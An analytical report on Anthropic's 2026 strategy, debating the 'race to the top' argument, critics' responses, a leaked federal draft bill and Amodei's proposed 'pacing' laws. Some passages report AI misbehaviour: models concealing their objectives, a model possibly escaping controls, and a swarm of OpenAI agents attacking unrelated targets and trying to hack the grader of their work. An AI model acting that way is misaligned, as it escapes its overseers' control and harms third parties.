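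He also acknowledged that most of his examples concern misuse more than loss of control. The biological safeguards and the ban on PRC-controlled customers make it harder for dangerous people to use Claude, but they do little to prevent Claude from pursuing aims of its own. Delaying the release of Mythos did not greatly reduce that danger either, because Anthropic was using the model internally in the meantime. Mythos could have tried to interfere with the company's research or escape its controls before any customer had access.

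The risk reports and some of the laws that Anthropic supported do address loss of control, mainly through disclosure. Calvin's complaints about automated research and the abandoned promise to pause concerned how fast Anthropic was developing AI, and nothing on Amodei's list required it to slow down. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in its own filing that Claude now performs a growing share of its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. The company added that models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

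## Does competing at the frontier make the industry safer?

Nothing on Amodei's list of costly decisions required Anthropic to develop AI more slowly, and he doesn't accept that falling behind would have been safer. He believes that other companies copy good practices, and that they copy a leading company most. His argument has four steps:

1. Other companies and countries will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
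2. A responsible lab at the frontier can show that safety precautions work and that a company can afford them.
3. Rivals, customers and lawmakers then raise their standards.
4. The higher standards reduce the danger by more than the added competition increases it.

### How the argument developed

Anthropic wrote of a "race to the top" in September 2023, when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It hoped other labs would adopt similar rules and then have to solve safety problems to keep competing. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He said rivals had taken it up after Anthropic, partly to avoid looking less responsible, and that he was glad to lose the advantage.

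In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". In the November sequel, he explained how this works in hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

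In October Amodei put more weight on being ahead. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he said the effect was far stronger for a company at the frontier and called this "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". He qualified this in November, saying that a company that is behind can still have some effect and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and resigned in about August 2026, thinks the company's strategy drifted. Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. The race-to-the-top argument can justify all three positions, so it gives a company little guidance on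 when to stop accelerating.

### Would others build it anyway?

Others would almost certainly build powerful AI without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google would still be competing if Anthropic closed tomorrow, and a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws within about eight months. But how soon powerful AI arrives depends partly on what the leading companies do.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development needed to slow down. If each company is racing mainly because the others are, an agreement could slow them all down. It would eventually have to cover China, which is much harder.

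Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last.

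### What Anthropic has shown to be practical

Anthropic has shown that a company can block dangerous biology questions, delay a model and publish embarrassing risk reports while its revenue grows by 45% in a quarter. This is useful evidence against any rival that says such precautions would ruin its business.

It has not shown that a lab can reliably control a much more powerful model. METR thought the risk from July's models was low mainly because of their limited abilities. Amodei also acknowledges that Anthropic had incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though less severe.

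Anthropic's example can also discourage rivals from making safety promises. When it dropped its promise to pause, it gave every other lab a reason to think such a promise was impractical, since even the company best known for safety had given it up.

### Have rivals followed?

Safety frameworks are the best-known case. OpenAI published one in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Like Anthropic's, both called for stricter safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities.

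But the labs were also under outside pressure. METR, then under another name, had been promoting the same idea. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. Dubach therefore argues in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top. Anthropic's example and the outside pressure probably both mattered, because a government can more easily ask for something that one company has already produced.

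The timing is some evidence against Amodei's claim about the frontier. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model and Anthropic was a much smaller company, yet the framework became its most widely copied practice. But writing a framework costs little, and Amodei could argue that only a market leader can get rivals to copy expensive practices.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access like an employee's, are a better test of that. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September 2026. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's. The timing fits his theory, but the summer's incidents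 and an invitation from the president had also given every lab a reason to act. Signing is also much easier than giving a critical outsider access to a company's training runs.

Rivals have often declined to follow Anthropic when doing so would mean giving something up. Amodei says some use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. OpenAI stopped supporting export controls on chips, and both OpenAI and Google disagreed with Anthropic over the Massachusetts bill on outside evaluation.

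Weaker rules may also spread. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor had already matched it. Nobody has shown that either company copied the other, but both were responding to the same competition.

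Anthropic's competitors sometimes set the example too. In November OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text, which labs usually guard because they reveal the pace of progress. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate, though he notes that OpenAI may expect to benefit if regulators use such figures.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) grants that the company has "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices, meaning that those practices would have been worse without Anthropic.

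State laws are better evidence. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Many other people worked on these laws, but Anthropic's support for SB 53 was public and drew attacks from the Trump administration. A law also applies to companies that don't care about their reputation for safety. Once California required large developers to publish their frameworks, a lab could no longer drop its framework just because a competitor had none.

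### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Anthropic may have sped up the commercial AI race before it sold anything, despite its caution about releasing its own model. It trained its first Claude model in 2022 and held it back from the public. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT that November after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. ChatGPT then set off the commercial race.

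Zarkesh believes the acceleration has since become significant. He says Anthropic has pushed the frontier forward directly and has pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He also says it has helped China through distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. He offers no measurements, but he worked at the company for almost two years. He also gives it "a great deal of credit" for safety measures such as delaying its next large training run.

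Whether Anthropic's strategy makes the world safer depends on the size of these effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic, and that better practices across the industry reduce it to 8%. Suppose also that each year by which Anthropic brings dangerous AI forward adds three percentage points, because there is less time to prepare. The total would be 9% if Anthropic brings it forward by four months, which is lower than without the company, but 11% if it brings it forward by a year, which is higher.

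Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. If he is right, speeding up AI development in the early years did little to set back safety research. But governments also needed that time to catch up with the technology, and Amodei said in June that they were lagging behind it.

He wrote in September that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, losing a year to acceleration now could greatly increase it.

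### The case for leaving

In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, appealed directly to employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" and said that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with getting the next model out.

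He rejected the arguments that a company should carry on to stop China getting there first, or because only that company would use the technology morally. He did so because, he said, no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely. If he is right, even the best lab may not be good enough.

Bengio also warned about motivated reasoning and admitted it had affected him. For years he played down the dangers so that he could keep doing work he loved. Zarkesh describes a similar problem at Anthropic. The company justifies pushing ahead partly by saying it doesn't trust its rivals, so the more charitably its staff think of OpenAI, the harder their own work is to justify. He worries that this distrust has already made cooperation between labs harder.

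Bengio granted that employees have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also had an interest in their leaving, since he was recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. The main problem with his advice is that the most worried employees would be the most likely to take it. If 200 of them left a lab of several thousand, development might barely slow, and the remaining staff would be less inclined to object to a dangerous release. But a large public departure could persuade governments to act, and so do more good than the same people could by staying.

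Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made a different argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He said he had no confident answer on whether it is moral for people to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that they can build it more safely than their competitors. But he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

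By that standard, Anthropic has to try to end the race it gives as its reason for building AI, not just behave better than OpenAI. Soares thinks the company has not even been frank about the danger. He writes that when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to a researcher who had recently resigned. In Amodei's defense, he has since called for a slowdown and proposed laws to enforce one. Soares's essay appeared eleven days before the most detailed of those proposals.

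Another objection is economic, and it applies even if the company's leaders are sincere. No lab can pay for frontier training from its own funds, so each must satisfy investors and suppliers of computing power who expect a return. A lab that gave up too much revenue would lose their money and then its place at the frontier. Over time, the only companies left at the frontier would be those that act as if they wanted to maximise profit.

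Anthropic's finances partly support this. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, it would need about twelve years to take in the $800 billion it has committed to chip contracts, so it has to keep growing very quickly. Zarkesh mentions a recent case in which Anthropic seems to have given in to competitive pressure. It had decided to end an arrangement under which it kept none of certain customers' data, then reversed the decision.

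But the objection goes too far if it means that a frontier lab can never make sacrifices. Anthropic gave up federal business and Chinese-controlled customers and still raised enormous sums. Investors evidently tolerate some lost business, particularly at a fast-growing company. They might tolerate less if growth slowed, or if a precaution threatened the company's lead.

### The case for holding a lead

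The most prominent defence from outside Anthropic came from the blogger Scott Alexander. His *Against SURA* (2026) criticised the view that safety-minded companies must stop on their own and raise awareness, whatever their competitors do. Alexander prefers a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together and spend the time on alignment research with the most advanced models available. They would first need a lead over everyone else, and the pause would last as long as the lead did.

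In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a blog post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) reached a similar conclusion on economic grounds. Decker argued that extra monitoring and delays cost money, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders stopped now, weaker companies would catch up and everyone would take greater risks, according to Decker.

Alexander's strategy differs from Amodei's race to the top, which Amodei says is not an attempt to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. Amodei's strategy could succeed if every lab copied Anthropic's precautions, even if Anthropic came third. Alexander's would fail in that case unless the labs ahead of Anthropic also agreed to stop. In practice, both strategies give Anthropic a reason to stay ahead.

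Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, found that troubling. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compared Alexander's plan with openly nationalistic calls for America to dominate AI. He wrote that the tone was very different, but both came down to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". Alexander replied that he had repeatedly named a mutual pause as his first choice (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). That answers the charge that he wants a race, but companies preparing for his second choice would still be racing in the meantime.

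In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the burden of proof on those who keep building, because they create the danger. He also objected that advancing AI uses up the time a lead is supposed to provide. For example, a lab would lose time overall if it gained two months on its rivals by bringing everyone's progress forward a year.

Anthropic's lead may also be too short to use. CA23 estimates that it may end up being less than a month. Alexander's plan could provide more time if OpenAI and Google joined the pause, because the relevant lead would then be the three labs' lead over the next developer. But Anthropic would have to trust OpenAI and Google, and it has justified racing them on the grounds that they are untrustworthy.

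### What the draft bill does to the argument

As Hashim described it, the political side of Anthropic's bet was that leading in AI would give the company a say in Washington policymaking. CA23 agrees that commercial success is extremely useful for gaining that influence. Influence over the law is therefore one of the main benefits Anthropic's supporters can set against the harm of a faster race.

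This makes a weak bill more damaging to the argument than a questionable product decision. When Anthropic buys more chips or releases a model early, it adds to the downsides of its strategy, but a supporter can reply that the influence it gains outweighs them. Using that influence to propose a law under which the government could hardly ever block a model reduces the benefit. The influence could even become harmful, because a bad proposal does more damage when it comes from a company that Congress listens to.

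The draft would also have undone some of the strategy's best results. Hashim says it would have displaced three state laws, the same three that Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. Federal rules would have replaced much of what those laws require, but a state could no longer have required every lab to adopt Anthropic's next good idea about outside evaluation. Rivals could still have adopted the idea voluntarily, but they have been slow to do so when it costs them money.

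Anthropic can reply that this was a single draft, that no member of Congress introduced it, and that Cimino, in the statement Mowshowitz quotes, promised to revise it. One bad draft, weighed against three state laws already passed, doesn't show that the company's influence has done more harm than good.

But Anthropic's draft should be compared with the law Congress might have passed without the company's help. The FRONTIER Act was already in committee, so Anthropic's influence was useful only if it led to something better. Its draft improved on the Act by covering more companies and strengthening some security rules. Had Anthropic offered those provisions as amendments, the episode would have counted in favour of its strategy of competing at the frontier.

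### How to measure the strategy's effect

The best evidence of imitation would be an expensive practice that Anthropic adopted first, that no government had requested, and that rivals took up within months. Using embedded evaluators may come close to meeting this standard, despite the White House accord, if OpenAI and Google give outsiders as much access as Anthropic does and keep doing so after political attention fades.

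Rivals' recruitment records would also help test Amodei's claim about hiring, because companies often ask candidates why they turned down a job. If he is right, the records should show candidates citing a particular safety practice shortly before the rival adopted it. His own impression is weaker evidence, because he hears mostly from people who chose Anthropic.

Researchers can test Amodei's claim about the frontier by comparing 2023, when Anthropic trailed OpenAI, with 2026, when it had some of the best models. If leading makes Anthropic's influence on rivals far stronger, they should have copied its costly practices much more often in 2026 than in 2023, after allowing for the greater public pressure on all of them. To assess the harm, researchers would need to know whether Anthropic's actions led rivals to bring forward releases or move computing power into automated research.

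Anthropic could also run the experiment itself by pausing. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading lab publicly stop training more capable models and move the staff to alignment and products. The lab would resume training if others did not follow. Anthropic would risk far more by pausing than by publishing a policy, so a pause would be a much stronger test of whether rivals follow its example. Irving acknowledges that the evidence might be ambiguous, since a competitor could say it had paused while continuing smaller experiments, and that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence.

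## Why did Anthropic write the bill this way?

Cimino and Amodei gave the main insider accounts of how the draft came about, and both were defending Anthropic at the time. Outsiders have mostly had to infer the company's motives from the text. Four explanations have some support, and each would lead us to expect a different kind of bill.

If Anthropic was protecting its sales, it would write duties it already meets and make it hard for anyone to take a model off the market. If it feared a hostile administration, it would care more about who enforced the duties than how heavy they were, and would move decisions from officials to judges. If it was guessing what Congress could pass, the draft should look like a compromise, with concessions where opponents of regulation were strongest. If nobody senior checked the text, it should have gaps and contradictions that help no one in particular.

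### Commercial interest

Anthropic wrote the draft while it was preparing to sell shares. It had submitted a confidential version of its prospectus by June, when its annualized revenue was $47 billion, up from about $14 billion in February, according to *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. It filed the public version on 26 October, ten days after the leak.

In the filing, Anthropic described the government as a source of business risk. Nolan reports that the listed risks include the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation, and that Anthropic warned AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that it could lose customers linked to China because of future American rules. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if that plan failed.

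That plan may be related to one omission from the draft. As 陈 noted, Anthropic's June framework named four dangers, but the draft let the government block a model over only three of them. The fourth was automated research, which Anthropic tells investors it can't do without. The link is suggestive, but Anthropic had described automated research mainly as something that makes the other three dangers worse, and Hashim praised the draft's separate provisions on it.

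Rijo reports that a blocking order under the draft would have lasted 45 days at first. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, 45 days of sales come to about $8 billion, so an order against a model that accounted for half of those sales would have put about $4 billion at risk.

Lobbying costs far less. Anthropic reported to Congress that it spent $280,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $720,000 in 2024 and a little over $3 million in 2025. OpenAI's spending grew faster at first, from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Companies have to report which bills and subjects they lobbied on, but not which clauses they wanted, so the growth is compatible with all four explanations.

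Some of Anthropic's political spending fits the commercial explanation badly. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED (2026) that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. The company was also pressing states for tougher laws that would cover Anthropic itself.

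Another commercial explanation is that Anthropic wanted strict rules to keep competitors out. When Anthropic published its framework in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying "to lock in its own dominance". 陈 made a similar charge against the draft, writing that established companies could adapt most cheaply while newcomers would have to pay an absurdly high price to enter.

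The draft supports the simpler charge, that Anthropic was protecting itself from the government, better than the charge that it was trying to keep out competitors. It let evaluators certify themselves and compete on price, a rule that a company trying to avoid scrutiny might well have written. If the aim had been to keep out competitors, Anthropic would have wanted outside evaluation to be expensive.

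### Fear of a hostile administration

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Neither side gave way, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

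The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on American systems, and it threatened Anthropic's business with every company that works for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the ban and the designation. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court in June, according to The Next Web, and still counted the Pentagon among its business risks in October.

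The officials who disliked Anthropic disagreed about how much to regulate AI. In May, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* relayed a Politico report that Sacks favoured little or no regulation, while Hegseth, who had blacklisted Anthropic, was pushing for stricter controls on advanced models such as Mythos, Anthropic's best model. Commerce's export restrictions followed in June.

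A company in that position would have good reason to bar other departments from suspending a model and to leave the decision to a judge. Hashim called the draft the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch" and now focused on protecting itself. He also quoted Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Both men inferred a motive from the text and recent events.

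Amodei came close to confirming part of this in his December post, translated in full in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), when he said that parts of the government had treated Anthropic with hostility partly because it campaigned for regulation. But he did not say that this hostility had shaped the draft, and he gave a different reason for preferring courts.

He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models doesn't have to follow a disciplined process and may approve more than it should, while one that has to justify its decisions, for example to a court, tends to be stricter and more careful. A rule that sounds lenient can therefore be strict in practice. He asked critics not to dismiss the idea just because it also suits Anthropic.

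This could be true of a system in which an agency must approve every model before release. Under Anthropic's draft, though, a model would have stayed in use unless Commerce acted, so officials who found the court case too difficult could have left the model available by doing nothing. Having to persuade a judge would probably have made Commerce more careful about the cases it brought, but it would also have reduced their number.

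The draft also protected Anthropic unevenly. It would have stopped the Pentagon from suspending a model, but in February Hegseth had instead used a power over military suppliers, which the reported clause on suspensions would not obviously have limited. The clause also did not cover Commerce's June restrictions. Lawyers determined to prevent a repeat of 2026 would probably have covered both actions.

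### SB 1047 and the judgement about what could pass

In his December post, Amodei described Anthropic's legislative record as an effort to get the strongest laws that were politically possible. He traced the approach to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Supporters on social media expected it to pass, he wrote, but he soon concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. Anthropic was not yet large enough to count, and the big companies hated the bill far more than they did most legislation.

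He decided to seek a compromise. For several weeks he spent many hours a day on the bill while running a company of 500 people. He asked other companies about their objections, read sceptics such as the policy writer Dean Ball, and studied regulation in other industries. He drafted several alternative designs, discussed them with the bill's sponsors, and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments.

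Axios (2024) reported on that letter in July, saying that Anthropic did not support the bill but was suggesting changes that could shift its position. The company wanted less enforcement before harm occurred and wanted to drop a planned state agency. Under its proposal, a developer's safety plan would have mattered mainly after a catastrophe, when a court was deciding whether the developer was liable.

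Legislators accepted much of this. According to *California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed*, they removed the agency, along with the attorney general's power to sue before an incident occurred. The final bill still allowed a lawsuit before harm if a violation posed an imminent risk to public safety. The imminence condition in the 2026 draft may have come from this provision, although nobody at Anthropic has said so.

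On 21 August 2024, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but "we are not certain of this", as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported. He says he also phoned Newsom to repeat the company's position. Anthropic had tried to soften the industry's opposition and, in his view, nearly succeeded, but the other companies still found the bill too strict.

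The public record supports his account of how strong the opposition was. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow progress and that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Most of the companies the bill covered opposed it, though some became quieter after the amendments. But we can't tell from the record whether the original bill had no chance of becoming law, because Newsom vetoed the amended one too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building large models, had endorsed the bill that August, so one developer's support was evidently not enough.

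When the letter became public, some critics objected that it would remove the bill's main way of preventing a catastrophe and rely on lawsuits that no company could afford to lose. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* presents the account of anonymous supporters, who had seen the bill get through the whole legislature. People on that side thought Anthropic had weakened a bill that was doing well and then supported it only half-heartedly.

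Amodei drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks safety advocates pushed too strong a bill, turned it into a tribal fight on social media, and so helped create the organised opposition to AI regulation that Anthropic spent 2025 and 2026 fighting. He still believes his more cautious approach was better. He may be right about the backlash, but companies with billions of dollars at stake would probably have organised against regulation anyway.

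In 2024, well before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was already asking lawmakers working on SB 1047 to limit enforcement before harm occurred and to avoid creating a powerful agency. California's government had not treated the company badly. Fear of the Trump administration may have strengthened this preference, but it can't have created it.

Anthropic's preference could have come from commercial interest or from a sincere belief that officials did not yet know which precautions worked. Anthropic gave the second reason in its 2024 letter. By 2026 it was calling for binding tests and a power to block models, so it evidently thought the science had improved. Its draft still gave Commerce very little discretion.

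### What Anthropic said about New York's RAISE Act

Anthropic made similar complaints about New York's RAISE Act. After the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that some of its key definitions were too broad and that its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was very short. He warned that companies might report so many trivial events that officials would miss serious ones. He also said the state might enforce the law without first giving a company a chance to correct a fault, and that multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations were a real risk to smaller companies.

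Bores, the bill's sponsor, called much of this misleading or inflammatory. He replied that the bill covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for the final training of a frontier model, and that courts usually save maximum fines for severe violations. The financial industry already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and the first report could be short. In his view, giving companies a right to fix problems before enforcement would make the law nearly toothless.

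Bores made the stronger argument about small companies, since a firm that spends $100 million on one stage of training is not small. Clark's point about definitions was more reasonable, because a vague duty to report can produce a lot of useless paperwork. Critics were especially angry because they thought Anthropic existed partly to support laws like this one. One argued that there was no good case for working at Anthropic if it opposed the bill.

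Clark wrote that ideally the country would have a single rule, and he disliked New York's 72-hour deadline. The 2026 draft's preemption would have served both preferences, which makes it less likely that the preemption was entirely an accident. However, Anthropic's June framework had set much stricter conditions for preemption.

Anthropic later claimed some credit for the RAISE Act, which still has the 72-hour deadline. It can fairly say that it opposed parts of the bill and supported the final compromise. But Amodei doesn't mention the New York dispute in his December history, though he covers SB 1047 and SB 53 at length. Of the three cases, the dispute fits least easily with his account of a company always pushing for the strongest achievable law.

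### How Anthropic prepared the draft

Cimino and Amodei agree that the draft began with requests from Congress. In December, Amodei added that he had told the team to go ahead because he wanted to show the company was serious and not just making a public gesture. He also thought federal legislation might, for the first time, do something more useful than override state law.

Anthropic became more modest over time about what the draft was meant to do. When it leaked, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", Bot Mutiny reports. Two days later, Cimino said it left out some of what the company wanted in law. In December, Amodei described it as a quick attempt to be useful, to which others would add their own pieces. He wrote that it was not meant as a complete proposal, a first draft, or even a starting point for negotiations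 over AI safety law in 2027.

If the draft was a partial translation of Anthropic's own framework, as Amodei described it, political realism can't explain its weak parts. Cimino had pointed out that some members of Congress would not support a bill without limits on regulation. That is a reason to make concessions in a bill intended to pass, but there was no need for them in a translation of the framework. Anthropic could have written down what it wanted and let members of Congress bargain over it.

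The timing also counts against that explanation. In June, Axios wrote that Anthropic's proposals went "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration" in Washington. By the end of September, after the summer's incidents and the introduction of the FRONTIER Act, strong legislation looked easier to pass. Yet the draft would have required less than the framework. Mowshowitz called it "a very bad sign" that Anthropic would offer such a template as late as September.

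There is good evidence that the draft had little senior review. Amodei had not read it, and he says he would have read every word twice if he had been trying to get it passed. According to Rijo, the text repeatedly refers to an "[Enforcement Authority]" in brackets, even though its definitions name the Commerce Department. It is also labeled "Attorney Work Product", a term lawyers use for confidential legal preparation, which seems odd for a document intended for congressional offices.

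The placeholder might explain the gap in Anthropic's protection against Commerce. If the drafters wrote the ban on action by other agencies before they chose an enforcer, they may not have noticed that they were exempting the department behind the June restrictions. This is speculation, but it is hard to see why a careful drafter would leave the gap on purpose.

### Which explanation fits the text?

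No single explanation accounts for the whole draft:

| Feature of the draft | Commercial interest | Fear of the administration | What could pass | Poor review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong security terms | Mixed: costly, but they protect valuable models | Little bearing | Poor fit: nobody had to offer them | Poor fit |
| Self-certified evaluators | Good fit | Good fit: officials can't misuse licences | Poor fit: the FRONTIER Act had licensing | Possible |
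| No rulemaking on safety standards | Good fit | Good fit | Poor fit: the FRONTIER Act had it | Possible |
| A judge who defers to nobody | Good fit | Good fit | Possible | Poor fit: it looks deliberate |
| Broad preemption | Good fit | Poor fit | Good fit | Good fit: Amodei called it a mistake |

Fear of the administration is a poor explanation for the bill's broad preemption clause, which would have moved power to Washington. A company that feared federal officials might prefer to keep the states involved, since California and New York were less likely to punish it for offending the president. Better explanations are that Anthropic wanted one set of rules, was bargaining with Republicans, or drafted the clause carelessly.

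The strong security terms are evidence against the most cynical reading. Defending against disloyal staff and well-equipped spies is expensive, and Anthropic could have left those duties out without attracting much criticism. But the duties also limit a company's independence very little, because it can spend heavily on guarding its models and still decide for itself whether to release them.

Commercial interest and fear of the administration would both lead Anthropic to write the same provisions on licensing, rulemaking and the courts, so we can't tell from the text which mattered more. Amodei's own proposals offer a way to distinguish the two motives. In August he had endorsed a regulator modelled on FINRA, which is not a government department. Such a body could license evaluators and raise standards over time while giving politicians fewer chances to punish a company they disliked.

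That should have appealed to a company worried mainly about political abuse, whereas one worried mainly about its sales might not want a stronger regulator of any kind. The draft, last edited a month or more later, gave the job to a cabinet department but did not let it set standards for evaluators or safe models. This points somewhat towards commercial interest, unless the team had not yet taken that idea into account, as it had not yet done with his September essay.

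## What has Anthropic said it will support instead?

On 12 September 2026, five weeks before the draft bill leaked, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. At the end of November, he turned that appeal into an outline for a federal law that would let the government halt a model's training.

### From September to November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and this progress could become too fast for people to understand and control. The second was an attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take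 over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier lab, common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with governments such as China's. Anthropic committed to the first. The second was harder, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. He acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

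In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race. The November essay partly answers him by asking Congress to set the rules.

In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Cimino said Anthropic left these ideas out of the draft because it was "still working on if or how they can be converted into policy language". This is believable for a waiting period, which had no obvious model in existing law, and Anthropic last edited the draft only 17 days after the September essay appeared. The explanation is less convincing for checks on models used inside a company, which the FRONTIER Act already covered.

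### The five measures

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei lists five principles for legislation. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh describes them in two commentaries, beginning with *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company would assess a frontier model's risks each time it started training the model or using it internally. It would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
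2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside each lab and check that its safety practices worked as it described. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to the examiners that the Federal Reserve places in banks.
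4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. The government could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth measure overlaps with the second but goes further. The government could hold back a new model if the lab's security had not kept up with the model's abilities, even if tests found no specific way for the model to cause a catastrophe. Parekh thinks the two measures together come close to a licence to train, which the government could refuse "even absent an imminent risk".

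In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that labs spend on making models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward safety work. A lab with poor security would be allowed to proceed past a threshold once it fixed the problem, whereas the fix would gain it nothing if all labs faced the same computing limit.

This is close to the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. Amodei now wants the law to impose a similar rule on every frontier lab. That fits his view that one lab pausing alone achieves little. It would also mean that Anthropic no longer decides for itself whether to pause.

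Much of the fifth measure's strength would depend on how much evidence the law demanded. A strict agency might have blocked Mythos 5 because of METR's doubts about Anthropic's August report, while a lenient one might have accepted the report.

### Why wait before using a new model?

The waiting period targets AI research because a model that is better at it can help build an even better AI researcher. Amodei says models cannot yet build their successors without human help but could do so "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

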